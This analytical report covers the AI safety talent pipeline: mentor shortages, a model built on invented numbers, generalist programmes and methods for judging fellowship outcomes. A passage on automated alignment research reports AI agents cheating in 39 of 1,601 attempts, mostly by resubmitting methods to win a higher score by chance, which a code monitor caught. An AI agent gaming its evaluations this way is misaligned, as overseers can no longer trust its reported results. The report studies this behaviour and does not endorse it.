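In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees worked at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organizations, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. Most led a team or programme, or had founded an organization.

According to MATS, a shortage of senior people who can supervise others is the main constraint on technical organizations. Many talented juniors want to join, and organizations sometimes have the money to pay them, but each senior researcher can guide only a few before the quality of supervision drops. Employers therefore hire people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute immediately.

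The shortage also affects how employers judge applicants. A bad hire uses up supervision they can't spare, so they rely heavily on the opinions of people they trust who have worked with the applicant. One employer complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. Employers learn much more from a reference by a known safety researcher who has supervised many fellows, and such a reference is a large part of what a fellow like Ines gains from her summer.

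Some jobs remain closed even to fellows with a good reference. AI companies separate research on new safety methods from the work of building those methods into products. Engineers who do the product work have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and they usually need years of industry experience. The companies tend to fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. Unlike the others, a few larger organizations had enough supervisors for new staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

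MATS calls the report a synthesis of impressions and gives no count for most of its findings. It chose the organizations using its own knowledge of the field, and it spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS also has an interest in the result, because employers who depend on fellowships for references need programs like MATS. These limitations do not disprove the central finding, which fits what mentors have said elsewhere.

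The interviews are weaker evidence about why employers are so selective. An employer with hundreds of applicants for one post will usually choose an experienced person, even if it has plenty of staff willing to supervise a junior. To test whether a shortage of supervisors is limiting junior hiring, a funder could pay for several extra supervisors at a few organizations and see whether those organizations hire more juniors.

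### A model with invented numbers

A simple model, whose starting values are all invented, shows how quickly a shortage of mentors could develop. There are 100 mentors, each of whom can supervise two fellows a year, and programmes have trained 200 fellows in each of the last few years. Of the fellows who get good supervision, 15% become mentors three years after their training year. Each year 10% of mentors leave.

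Intake doubles every year, while the number of mentors grows more slowly. In the first year, 10 mentors leave and 30 former fellows become mentors, bringing the total to 120. The total rises to 138 in the second year and 154 in the third. It reaches 175 in the fourth, when the first fellows trained under the larger group of mentors become mentors.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
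| Mentors | 100 | 120 | 138 | 154 | 175 |
| Fellows | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Fellows per mentor | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| Fellows with good supervision | 200 | 240 | 276 | 308 | 350 |

By the fourth year, only 11% of fellows have a mentor with enough time for them, even though the number of mentors has grown by 75%. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

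| Assumption changed | Fellows per mentor in year 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 18.3 |
| Fellows become mentors after one year instead of three | 15.4 |
| No mentor ever leaves | 14.0 |
| 30% of well-supervised fellows become mentors, including those trained earlier | 10.6 |
| Intake grows by 20% a year instead of doubling | 2.4 |

The growth of intake matters most by a wide margin. If programmes trained as many fellows as mentors could supervise, the number of mentors would eventually grow by about 13% a year. Doubling the share of fellows who become mentors would raise this to about 27%. Any intake that keeps growing faster than the number of mentors will eventually exceed what they can supervise, and an intake that doubles will do so immediately.

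The model makes the favourable assumption that each mentor gives two fellows proper attention and the others almost none. If mentors divided their time equally, perhaps no fellow would get enough, and none trained from the first year onwards would become a mentor. There would then be 139 mentors in the fourth year, each with 23 fellows.

In other respects the model's assumptions are too pessimistic. No major fellowship has doubled its intake every year, and programmes can recruit mentors who never did a fellowship. At MATS, the number of fellows per mentor fell from about three in winter 2023–24 to 1.2 in summer 2026, whereas in the model it rises. Part of the fall is because many of the newer mentors share their fellows, but MATS evidently recruited mentors at least as fast as it added fellows.

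The doubling is closer to what has happened to applications, which rose two and a half times in six months at SPAR. The model is best read as a warning about what would happen if programmes added places as fast as applications grew.

### Which consequences have appeared

The concern that fellows are getting less supervision is mostly unproven so far. Individual fellows have complained, such as the MATS fellow with a remote mentor, but no programme has published figures showing that fellows get less of a mentor's time than they did three years ago. Programmes have grown largely by adding mentors, some of them less experienced, as SPAR has done. If supervision has become worse, it may be because the average mentor knows less, which the number of fellows per mentor would not measure.

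Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. Of these, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship: 12.4% had done one before and 11.1% did one afterwards. The share who went on to another was 20.2% at ERA (a research fellowship in Cambridge), 6.9% at MATS, and zero at two of the smallest programmes.

If 12.4% of the 2,000 research fellows in 2026 have done a fellowship before, they take up about 250 places. The real number could well be higher, because Clay relied on LinkedIn profiles, which he thinks cover a third to a half of all alumni, and people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. His sample also includes current fellows, who haven't had time to do another.

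Clay thinks repeat fellowships look inefficient, and they take supervision away from newcomers. A commenter compared them to students doing several internships before they graduate, and added that about 10% of each MATS cohort had been through MATS before. The comparison is a reasonable defence when a fellow moves from interpretability to governance, or from a first project to a much harder one. It is less convincing when a fellow with several published papers returns because she can't afford to continue her research without a stipend. A grant would suit her better and free her mentor to supervise someone else. Nobody has counted how many repeats are of each kind.

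Six of the 36 fellows in MATS's 2024 extension had no job when MATS reported on them. There are 2,000 fellows a year and far fewer new technical posts, which suggests that many more will struggle to find work, but no one has followed a whole year's graduates to find out. Some people worry that graduates who can't find safety work will lose their skills or leave the field, which would waste most of the effort spent on training them. Other graduates will find good jobs in ordinary software companies and may come back when there are more openings.

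The hardest fear to test is that rapid growth produces people who extend existing research agendas and never question them. Mentors offer projects based on their own work, and a fellow with ten weeks has good reason to pick one that will give her something to show an employer. One MATS mentor who walked around a recent poster session thought a large majority of the projects were shallow. He accepted that deep work is difficult in three months, and has since looked for fellows who would be happy to spend the whole time thinking. An applicant without a technical background reported the same problem, having found mostly mentors who wanted to test very specific hypotheses.

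This is some evidence of imitation, but it doesn't show that growth caused it. A programme with three mentors could be even narrower than one with a hundred. The more likely danger is that programmes under pressure to place graduates will train the kind of people employers want now. In the MATS interviews, technical organizations mostly wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments within someone else's agenda. MATS suggests that the field may gain more from people who can set new agendas, even though fewer employers currently ask for them.

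### Research managers and senior recruits

Research managers could increase capacity within months, with no need to wait for new mentors. In the invented model, if managers saved each mentor enough time to supervise three fellows well instead of two, the number of good places in the first year would rise from 240 to 360.

A manager may not save that much time, because the mentor still has to judge whether the experiment is worth running. Managers would also be most useful to fellows who mainly need help staying organized, but the employers MATS interviewed most wanted people with research taste. Good research managers are hard to find, partly because so few programmes train people for anything other than research.

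Recruiting senior researchers adds mentors without the three-year wait. In the model, 15% of well-trained fellows become mentors after three years, so programmes would have to train 133 fellows well to gain 20 mentors. Persuading 20 experienced researchers to move from universities or industry would add the same number almost at once. If 20 moved every year, each mentor would have about 13 fellows in the fourth year instead of 18, but this improvement would still be far too small if intake kept doubling.

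Experienced researchers have more to lose than students by moving into AI safety. A professor of machine learning may have a laboratory, a pension and a family who don't want to move to Berkeley. She also has to learn which safety problems matter before she can advise anyone on them. A few organizations give career advice to such people, but nothing yet reaches them on the scale that student groups reach undergraduates. A short fellowship in which she learned the subject while co-supervising a project might work well, because she would add to mentor capacity before she finished.

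Governance programmes could place fellows with supervisors outside the field, which would take hardly any of safety researchers' time. The people MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how governments work and can't learn this from reading alone. They recommended placements with congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. An official who has spent 15 years getting rules through a ministry can teach a fellow about timing, compromise and whom to call, even if the official knows little about AI.

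Programmes could also turn more of their graduates into mentors. Some fellowship applicants have already published safety research on their own, and a programme could invite them to supervise a small project instead of admitting them as fellows. Experience from Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers to open-source software with mentors, suggests that programmes can easily neglect to keep the people they train. The 15 mentors in *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), a study of how generative AI is changing that programme, described few practices aimed at keeping contributors, although some of those who stay become mentors.

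### Peers, bounties and other substitutes

Fellows already learn a lot from one another, as MATS alumni said in 2024. A peer can find a bug, explain a paper or point out that a graph doesn't support its caption. Programmes could organize more of this by pairing fellows to review each other's code every week.

Peers are much less useful when nobody in the group has done the kind of research they are attempting. Three beginners can agree on a mistaken interpretation of a result, and a reference from another fellow will not reassure an employer. Peer supervision therefore works best as a way to save mentors' time for questions only they can answer.

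A more radical proposal is to pay for results instead of supervising people. An organization would post a bounty on a research question, and anyone could try to answer it. This would let a capable person prove herself after every fellowship had rejected her. But someone has to check the answers, and an experienced mentor who considered the idea expected an hour with MATS fellows to produce more research than an hour setting and judging bounties. People without savings also can't work for nine months on the chance of a prize. Small bounties might still be useful for questions whose answers are quick to verify, and they could be combined with grants.

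### Longer evaluations and four-week trials

Some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer before hiring them, because a three-month fellowship often doesn't show whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Others wanted shorter, four-week work trials, which they thought would let them assess four to five times as many people.

A longer evaluation gives better information but uses more mentor capacity. A mentor who supervises two people at a time for six months instead of three months can take half as many people. The reduction matters less if the mentor steps back in the second half, which is also the best test of whether the fellow can manage alone. MATS's extension already works roughly like this, and a reference written at the end of it should be considerably more informative than one written after ten weeks.

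The claim about four-week trials seems a little optimistic. Three months is only enough time for just over three four-week trials, so to assess four or five times as many people, a mentor would also need to take on about 25% to 50% more at a time. That may be possible if the mentor is only judging them. As MATS acknowledges, such trials would sacrifice research output, and the candidates would learn much less than fellows do.

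Short trials suit people who are already trained, such as an engineer who could take four weeks' leave to find out whether a safety team wants her. For beginners, they would mostly add another stage of selection. They increase the number of future mentors only if the people who pass them then get supervision.

A standard reference would be an easier improvement. Several employers wanted mentors to assess each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence on a common form, which would take a mentor perhaps half an hour per fellow. The form would need to ask for examples, because the available data on MATS mentors suggest that those who like a fellow tend to give high marks for everything. An employer learns more from "She abandoned her first idea in week three after finding that the effect came from the prompt" than from a score of eight out of ten for independence.

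### If AI does the junior work

All these remedies depend on employers still wanting the people programmes train. In the MATS interviews, organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of the coding and experiments. They expected it to become more valuable to have research taste and strategic judgement, and to be able to work with other people and direct AI systems. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had changed completely in three years.

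The interviewees reported that AI tools help senior engineers more than juniors. Senior engineers notice when a model has written badly designed code and tell it what to change. Juniors more often accept the code as it is, and a colleague later has to rewrite it. If this continues, a junior with an AI assistant could need more supervision than one without, because she can produce mistakes much faster.

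These forecasts come from a small number of employers. Nobody at MATS had systematically checked how accurate its previous report, from 2024, had been, though Teichman's impression was that its general direction had been right. Since the interviews, however, there has been a direct test of whether AI systems can do part of a safety researcher's job.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could speed up alignment research. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Chen was an Anthropic fellow.

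Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score on several public benchmarks. It repeated this process for up to two days. A separate monitor checked the code for rule-breaking, and a method failed if it made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

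For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, excluding the hire of computer chips. A researcher cost $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 per idea.

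The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 attempts. The best of 150 noisy scores will also somewhat overstate the agents' performance. The human group may not have included the strongest researchers, and people at leading AI companies might have had more time and better resources.

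The headline figures further exaggerate the agents' lead over human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while six researchers closed 20% on average. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so the best researcher must have closed around two-thirds of the gap.

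The result that should worry training programmes most is that agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a researcher's idea. Chen and colleagues did 30 runs of each kind. Employers expect research taste to protect people's jobs, but on these problems the taste of experienced researchers added nothing that the study could detect. Both groups of agents had read the same survey of existing work, though, so the experiment tested who should choose the starting point, not whether human ideas help at all.

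It also tested taste only where success was easy to measure. People had already decided that deception and sycophancy mattered and had built benchmarks for them. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and much alignment research has no score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on such questions could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model, even if no AI system had tried to sabotage the research.

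Agents also cheat occasionally. The monitors found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a final result, but the agents made little effort to hide the cheating. Someone has to design the checks and decide whether to believe them, and that person needs enough experience to be suspicious of a good result.

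It would make sense for programmes to spend less time implementing known methods and more time choosing questions, building measurements and finding flaws in results that look right. For example, a fellow could spend a week reviewing the output of ten automated experiments, two of which contain an error her mentor has planted. She would still need to write some code herself, because it is hard to recognize a bad experiment without having run experiments before.

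Automation could also change what mentors get out of mentoring. Many MATS mentors take fellows partly for help with their research. If agents can provide the same help for $4 an hour, some mentors may decide they no longer need a fellow. Others may let agents handle the routine work so that they have more time to teach. No good evidence yet shows which effect is larger, but a programme that relies on unpaid mentors should probably start asking them about this.

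### The case for continued growth

The shortage of mentors is a poor reason to stop increasing intake altogether. In the model, turning away 100 fellows whom mentors could have supervised well leaves the field with 15 fewer mentors three years later. Since mentors take so long to train, a field that expects to need many of them in 2029 has to start training them now. Many people in AI safety also expect much more funding over the next few years, and that money will achieve little if there is nobody to spend it well.

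Programmes also seem to have more potential mentors than they use. MATS now turns down most people who apply to mentor. It presumably has good reasons to reject many of them, but some could supervise a first project at a less selective programme. Anthropic has also widened the range of safety researchers who mentor its fellows.

Graduates can add capacity in ways the model leaves out. Several MATS alumni have founded organizations, which create jobs and eventually produce supervisors. Other graduates may use what they learned in government departments that never advertise AI safety jobs. Courses and student groups also use little of senior researchers' time, so they can grow much faster than fellowships as long as they don't promise participants a fellowship afterward.

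Fellowships should admit only as many people as their mentors can supervise well. MATS's move to three cohorts a year would raise its annual intake by half if cohorts stay the same size. That is safe if a third group of mentors supervises the extra cohort, but riskier if the same mentors have to supervise it without a break. A fellowship with 40 good mentors who can each supervise two people should admit about 80, even if it has 4,000 applicants and the 81st looks excellent. It could then spend some of the money it saved on finding that applicant a supervisor elsewhere.

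## The Generator Residency and the shortage of generalists

AI safety organizations struggle to hire generalists as well as senior researchers. Many spend months looking for people to run operations, manage programmes or lead a new group. Critics partly blame the training programmes, which produce many researchers and very few people for other roles.

Grantmaking is also short of people. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and that together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people gave away $300 million a year, each would be responsible for an average of almost $7 million. He says they already miss promising opportunities because nobody has time to assess them.

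### Clay's argument

Chris Clay, who also looked up what former fellows went on to do, argued against the programmes in August 2025. He had finished a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, then spent six months applying to other fellowships without success. He found more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships. Only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants.

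He first argues that a research fellowship that accepts fewer than 5% of applicants will mostly admit people who are exceptionally good at research. They tend to stay in the field, so an organization that later needs a manager or an advocate has mostly researchers to choose from. Someone better at research than 94% of people may just miss a fellowship, even though she would be better than 99% of them at working with governments. The job of working with governments may then go to a researcher for whom it is a second-best skill.

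Employers add to the problem by treating a fellowship as a sign of commitment. Clay imagines two applicants for a senior management job. One did MATS, became a safety researcher and was promoted to research manager. The other has a business degree, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay thinks many employers would consider the first more committed, even if the second had started an AI safety group in their spare time.

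Newcomers notice who gets hired and conclude that research is the respectable way into the field. Thousands apply for fellowships each year, while very few write to organizations to offer other kinds of work. So the next set of candidates is mostly researchers too.

An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the first applicant, but for a different reason. They had taught researchers to manage people, but didn't think they could teach a manager enough about the technical work to set priorities. They had also hired at least four people who looked less committed than either of Clay's applicants. The manager thought they might have missed two or three of these people if the person reading the applications hadn't understood what made them stand out. Employers already know what a place at MATS means, which supports Clay's point about fellowships as a hiring signal, even if they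 are looking for ability more than commitment.

The point about status is more doubtful. One reader thought leaders probably had the highest status in the field. Pay isn't always worse for generalists either. Kairos now offers them up to $200,000 a year in the San Francisco Bay Area, about what an Anthropic fellow would earn if the stipend lasted a full year. But a graduate choosing her first programme can't apply to be a leader, and most of the programmes open to her are for researchers.

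### What Kairos claimed in 2026

By April 2026 Kairos was arguing that generalists had become the field's biggest talent gap. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* presented this argument and announced the Generator Residency. Kairos based its view on two years of running programmes, its own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. It argued that good generalists were harder to find than good researchers, not that they achieved more.

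Kairos also cited its estimate of about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others in 2026. The first figure includes part-time participants at SPAR and AI Safety Camp, so it overstates how many people get a full fellowship. The second includes journalists, policy staff and Pathfinder's student organizers. Most of these organizers still want to be researchers, and with over 100 of them a semester, they could make up more than half of the 300. Kairos estimated that Pathfinder and Astra together led to only five to ten people a year being hired as field-building generalists.

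Kairos's most striking evidence is that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, whereas non-research vacancies attract hundreds of applicants but often no more than five who are qualified. Kairos didn't name the employers or give figures for each vacancy. Among non-research jobs, it counted only those that require more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides, so the comparison is little evidence of how hard it is to fill other jobs, such as accounting.

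### Why hundreds of applicants may not be enough

An employer that wants several uncommon qualities in the same person can have hundreds of applicants and nobody to hire. Suppose 300 people apply to run a fellowship, and 30% have relevant experience, 20% are strongly committed to reducing AI risk, and 10% know the field well. If these qualities are unrelated, only about two applicants have all three. If the employer stops requiring knowledge of the field, 18 qualify.

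The qualities are related in practice, since people who care about AI risk usually read about it. If everyone who knew the field were also committed, nine applicants would qualify. But the field is young, and many who know it best have never managed anything large, which would lower the number again.

Kairos thinks the missing quality is mostly knowledge of the field, combined with commitment. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) puts more weight on experience. It was written by generalists who were trying to enter AI safety. They contacted about 20 organizations and got seven interviews and one written response. They heard that there may be plenty of motivated juniors but too few senior people who have run things elsewhere and can deal with businesses and governments. One interviewee worked at a six-year-old organization that had no record of how it had made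 past decisions, so the interviewee had to track down former staff to find out.

The shortage doesn't affect everyone equally. The leader of a small research organization said it wasn't one of their main problems because they had recently filled their vacancy through a referral. Referrals were the most common hiring method described in these interviews. They help well-connected employers fill vacancies, but they don't help good applicants who lack connections.

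### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation created the Generator Residency to give generalists something like a research fellowship. The first cohort was due to run in Berkeley from June 15 to August 28, 2026, with a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. About 1,500 people applied for what became 27 places, an acceptance rate of roughly 2%, which was lower than that of MATS.

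Before the residency began, its organizers interviewed dozens of people in the field to find useful projects that nobody had time for, as they explain in *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*. Residents were to spend the first few weeks meeting people and refining their own proposals. They would then carry out a project, alone or in a group, with a budget and advice from generalists at organizations such as Redwood and METR.

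*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the projects while they were underway. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton were organizing Lateral Workshop, a three-day event for experienced professionals who might move into AI safety. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field and began testing a course for AI safety managers, who commonly learn by trial and error. Matt Handzel became chief of staff at a new organization, where he wrote job descriptions and looked for candidates. Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, the shared database of applicants.

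Like a research fellowship, the residency gives employers a reference and some work to judge. But most residents worked on finding, training or placing other people, and fewer helped run a research or policy organization. Finding and developing talent may be where they could do the most good, but the field also needs some of its generalists to help run the organizations that do direct work.

Kairos hopes to place a majority of the residents who want jobs in full-time roles within 12 months of the programme's end. If 20 of the 27 residents want jobs, it would need to place 11. Kairos has not yet published placement figures. Some residents could continue their projects for another three months, so an early count would miss people who hadn't started looking for work.

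### The MATS track for founders and field-builders

MATS opened its own track for generalists with the cohort that began on September 28, 2026. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, fellows design and launch something new with regular advice from people who have done it. MATS plans to run the track again in winter 2027.

| | Generator Residency | MATS founding and field-building track |
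|---|---|---|
| Length | About 11 weeks | 10 weeks in autumn 2026 |
| Possible extension | 3 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Stipend | $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Typical work | Run a project or support a leader | Launch an organization or programme |
| Experience | Mainly early-career | Depends on the mentor |
| Results | No placement figures yet | Too early |

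Some MATS mentors want people with substantial experience. One asks for either an AI safety track record, such as running a fellowship, or something impressive outside the field, such as five years of fast promotion at a leading consultancy. Halcyon, which backs new organizations in AI safety and security, wanted generalists with at least five years in recruitment or business operations. Familiarity with AI safety was helpful but not required.

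The amount of supervision also varies. A mentor at BlueDot offers at least two half-hour meetings a week, or ten hours over the programme. Halcyon schedules 45 minutes every other week, or less than four hours in total. Fellows can ask for extra calls, which someone starting her first organization will probably need.

Gen Stream, a new programme in London, is meant for people at an earlier stage. Its organizers warn that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply.

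### Whether to hire experienced outsiders

The world already has plenty of good managers, so AI safety may not need to train many of its own. Joping Chai, who manages people and operations at Apollo Research, came to the field from consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's public service, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. One employer in the interviews hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person learned enough within weeks and made the organization much more effective.

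A programme manager's job may be harder to learn. One of the people behind Kairos's April argument says that at a small organization the job involves strategic decisions almost every week, and that people who don't know the field tend to get them wrong. In that person's experience, learning enough about the field can take months, and people often don't manage it. A former head of a group in Australia and New Zealand also doubted that a few weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. Another organizer had struggled with outside hires and now recruits volunteers who have shown they get things done.

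Both sides are probably right, but about different jobs. Someone choosing researchers for a fellowship needs to know the research well, while someone arranging their visas and housing does not. Kairos accepts that staff in finance, law and human resources don't need this knowledge, but treats programme management as a job for insiders. A larger organization could split programme management, leaving the choice of fellows to existing staff and hiring an experienced outsider to run everything else. A team of three may have to look for one person who can do both.

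The field should recruit more widely for jobs that outsiders can learn quickly. Short events like Lateral Workshop suit a 45-year-old with a family much better than three months in Berkeley, and they cost far less per person. For jobs that take months to learn, the field needs deeper training for people who already know how to manage. The Generator Residency instead mostly gives early-career people with some knowledge of the field their first experience of running things. That will help fill junior vacancies now and senior ones in several years.

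Neither approach will help much if employers reject good people for poor reasons. One applicant with more than 12 years' experience building organizations says employers repeatedly turned them down at the CV stage because they had no background in AI safety. In the interviews, employers also disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment first, while others assumed that anyone willing to accept the salary and uncertainty must care enough. Most trusted work tests for operations jobs. Giving promising outsiders a test before rejecting them would take a few hours per vacancy, much less than training another cohort.

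### How strong is the evidence for a shortage of founders?

MATS says there are more promising ideas than people able to lead them, and Kairos lists founders among the hardest people to find, but neither gives figures. The Astra fellow who reviewed three years of writing on hiring found only anecdotes, and knew of no incubator that had reported a lack of good founders.

There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. Kairos plans to open its own incubator in early 2027 because it sees a gap in support for non-technical projects whose founders know the field well. This gap is a reason to help people who already want to start something, but it doesn't show that the field must train more founders. Incubators and funders also tend to look for credibility, which people in AI safety often earn through research, so they may be rejecting capable founders for the reason Clay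 gave.

Incubators could settle much of this by publishing how many more teams they would have backed with more money or places. If they are turning away good teams, the field should pay for more places and closer support. If they can't fill the places they have, the field should look for founders more widely, including among people who have already built a company or charity elsewhere. Until those figures exist, programmes should be cautious about encouraging fellows to found organizations, because each new one needs its own grant and staff, and good operations staff are already hard to find.

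## What the outcome figures can and cannot show

Training programmes publish little about their results. In September 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, audited the public claims of 17 of them. She used AI to find the claims, then checked each figure against the original page.

### The audit of 17 programmes

| What the audit looked for | Programmes that published it |
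|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| The response rate for the survey behind an outcome claim | 2 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

The zero in the first row matters most, because no placement rate can show a programme's counterfactual impact without a comparison group.

Readers cannot check some of the highest placement rates. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, gives a rate of 70% in an appeal for donations. Only Talos provides the numbers behind its figure (58 of 83), and neither organization has published an impact report.

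The audit has some errors. Four of its 17 entries are Kairos and three programmes that Kairos runs, so it covers 14 organizations. It says Kairos's retrospective covered about 80 people, but 80 is the number Kairos found in full-time jobs. It also lists MATS as having 60 fellows per cohort, half the number in summer 2026, and uses that figure to argue that MATS is too small to study alone. Thomas-Walters writes that every programme scores its applicants and rejects a large majority. That is true of the selective fellowships, but BlueDot's 2022 course accepted most of its applicants, and SPAR mentors choose their own mentees.

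None of this changes the first row, and ML4Good's later assessment has no comparison group either.

### What Clay's dataset covers

Besides counting repeat fellowships, *Where do AI safety fellows go* finds that about 80% of former fellows still work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay posted it on January 2, 2026. (Thomas-Walters dates it to January 2024 and notes that nobody has since answered his call for research on counterfactual impact, but they had had eight months, not more than two and a half years.)

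Clay used LinkedIn rather than a survey, so his figures depend on who mentions a fellowship on their profile. He found 218 people from MATS, which claims 446 alumni. Former fellows who now work outside AI safety, at a bank for example, have little reason to keep MATS on their profiles, but some senior safety researchers may also remove it to avoid messages from strangers.

Including the alumni Clay missed could lower the 80% figure considerably. If his sample covers half of all alumni, the top of his range, and only 50% of the rest work in AI safety, the true share is 65%. If it covers a third, the share is 60%.

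The 80% is also as rough as his estimate for the AI companies, because he judged by eye who worked in AI safety. A reader was surprised that the share was so high, and he replied that MATS reports nearly the same figure for its own alumni. This only weakly supports his figure, because people from MATS make up a third of his sample and MATS's definition of AI safety work may be just as loose.

The dataset is more useful for showing where two programmes can count the same person, as all four of Ines's programmes could count her. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and another 13 between ERA and the fellowship at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance.

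### Two questions behind every placement

A placement adds a worker to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the post would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. One programme could therefore place more people than another but add fewer workers to the field.

| | Fellowship | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 2,000 |
| Found a post in AI safety | 80 (80%) | 100 (5%) |
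| Of those, entered only because of the programme | 20 (a quarter) | 50 (half) |
| Of those, took a post that nobody as good would have filled | 10 (half) | 25 (half) |

The fellowship's placement rate is 16 times as high, but the course adds two and a half times as many workers, so a funder who compared only placement rates could choose the wrong programme. The course might still be worse value if it costs much more or if its 25 people do less important work.

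Programmes have at least tried to answer the first question, most by asking participants what they would have done otherwise. BlueDot's 2022 study did better by using the career plans people wrote on their application forms before the course.

Hardly anyone has tried the second. 80,000 Hours came closest when it reported that, in 15 cases where it had suggested a candidate to an employer, the employer hired someone it wasn't already considering. Even in those cases, the employer might have found an equally good person a month later.

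The value of one more good candidate must vary a great deal between jobs. If a research vacancy has dozens of qualified applicants, as Kairos says many do, the runner-up is probably almost as good as the person who gets it. If an organization has spent six months looking for a head of operations, one more good candidate may determine whether the post is filled.

The runner-up for a job may take another safety job and displace a third person, who displaces a fourth. If the number of jobs is fixed, the field gains only the difference between the newcomer and whoever ends up without a safety job. It gains much more if the newcomer founds an organization that creates ten jobs. Some of the jobs that fellows take exist only because the fellows were there to fill them, which makes AI safety harder to study than nursing, where most of the jobs that graduates will take already exist when they enrol.

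Employers are better placed than participants to say who else might have filled a job. When a manager hires one of its alumni, a programme could take a few minutes to ask who the next choice was and what the manager would have done if the alumnus hadn't applied. Records of how long vacancies stay open, and how often employers advertise them again, would help show which jobs are hard to fill.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

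Regression discontinuity is a method for answering the first question without a lottery. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Someone with 71 is probably no better than someone with 69, but only the applicant with 71 is admitted. If people just above 70 are much more likely than people just below it to work in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship is the most likely reason.

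The simplest version compares the two groups directly. Suppose 63% of applicants who scored 70 to 74 now work in AI safety, against 50% of those who scored 65 to 69. Part of that 13-percentage-point difference reflects the first group's higher scores. If each extra point on the score goes with one extra percentage point in the outcome, the five-point difference in average score accounts for five of the 13 percentage points, and the fellowship accounts for the other eight.

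A full regression discontinuity study makes this correction by fitting one line to the people below the cutoff and another to the people above it:

*Y* = *a* + *bD* + *c*(*S* − 70) + *dD*(*S* − 70)

*Y* is the chance of working in AI safety, *S* is the score, and *D* is 1 for people above the cutoff and 0 for people below it. The slope is *c* below the cutoff and *c* + *d* above it. The fellowship's effect is *b*, the gap between the two lines at a score of 70.

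In practice, some applicants who score above the cutoff decline their offers, and mentors sometimes choose applicants who score below it. A "fuzzy" version of the method allows for this by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in participation. If the share who do the fellowship rises by 60 percentage points at the cutoff and the share who work in AI safety rises by 12, the estimated effect of taking part is 20 percentage points.

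The method fails if staff adjust the scores after deciding whom they want. An applicant whose score they raise from 69 to 71 probably differs from those still below the cutoff in ways that matter for her career. The scores also need to measure the same qualities throughout. A manager with long experience of technical hiring warned Thomas-Walters that panel members often score different qualities under the same heading without noticing. At MATS, where each stream ranks its own candidates, a study would have to compare the last person admitted to each stream with the first one rejected from it.

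Programmes could apply the method to past cohorts now, because they already have the names and scores, and much of the career information is public. Starting from names would also avoid the gap in Clay's data, because a search could find people who never mention the fellowship. Searchers should treat both groups the same way, preferably without knowing who got in.

Past applicants supplied their data for an admissions decision, not for research. Thomas-Walters advises programmes either to ask these applicants for consent or to document a legal justification, and not to report individual results.

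### How many people a study needs

Most single cohorts are too small for this. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a simple comparison of two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A study needs about 94 people per group to detect a difference between 60% and 40%. It needs about 390 per group to detect a difference between 55% and 45%, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

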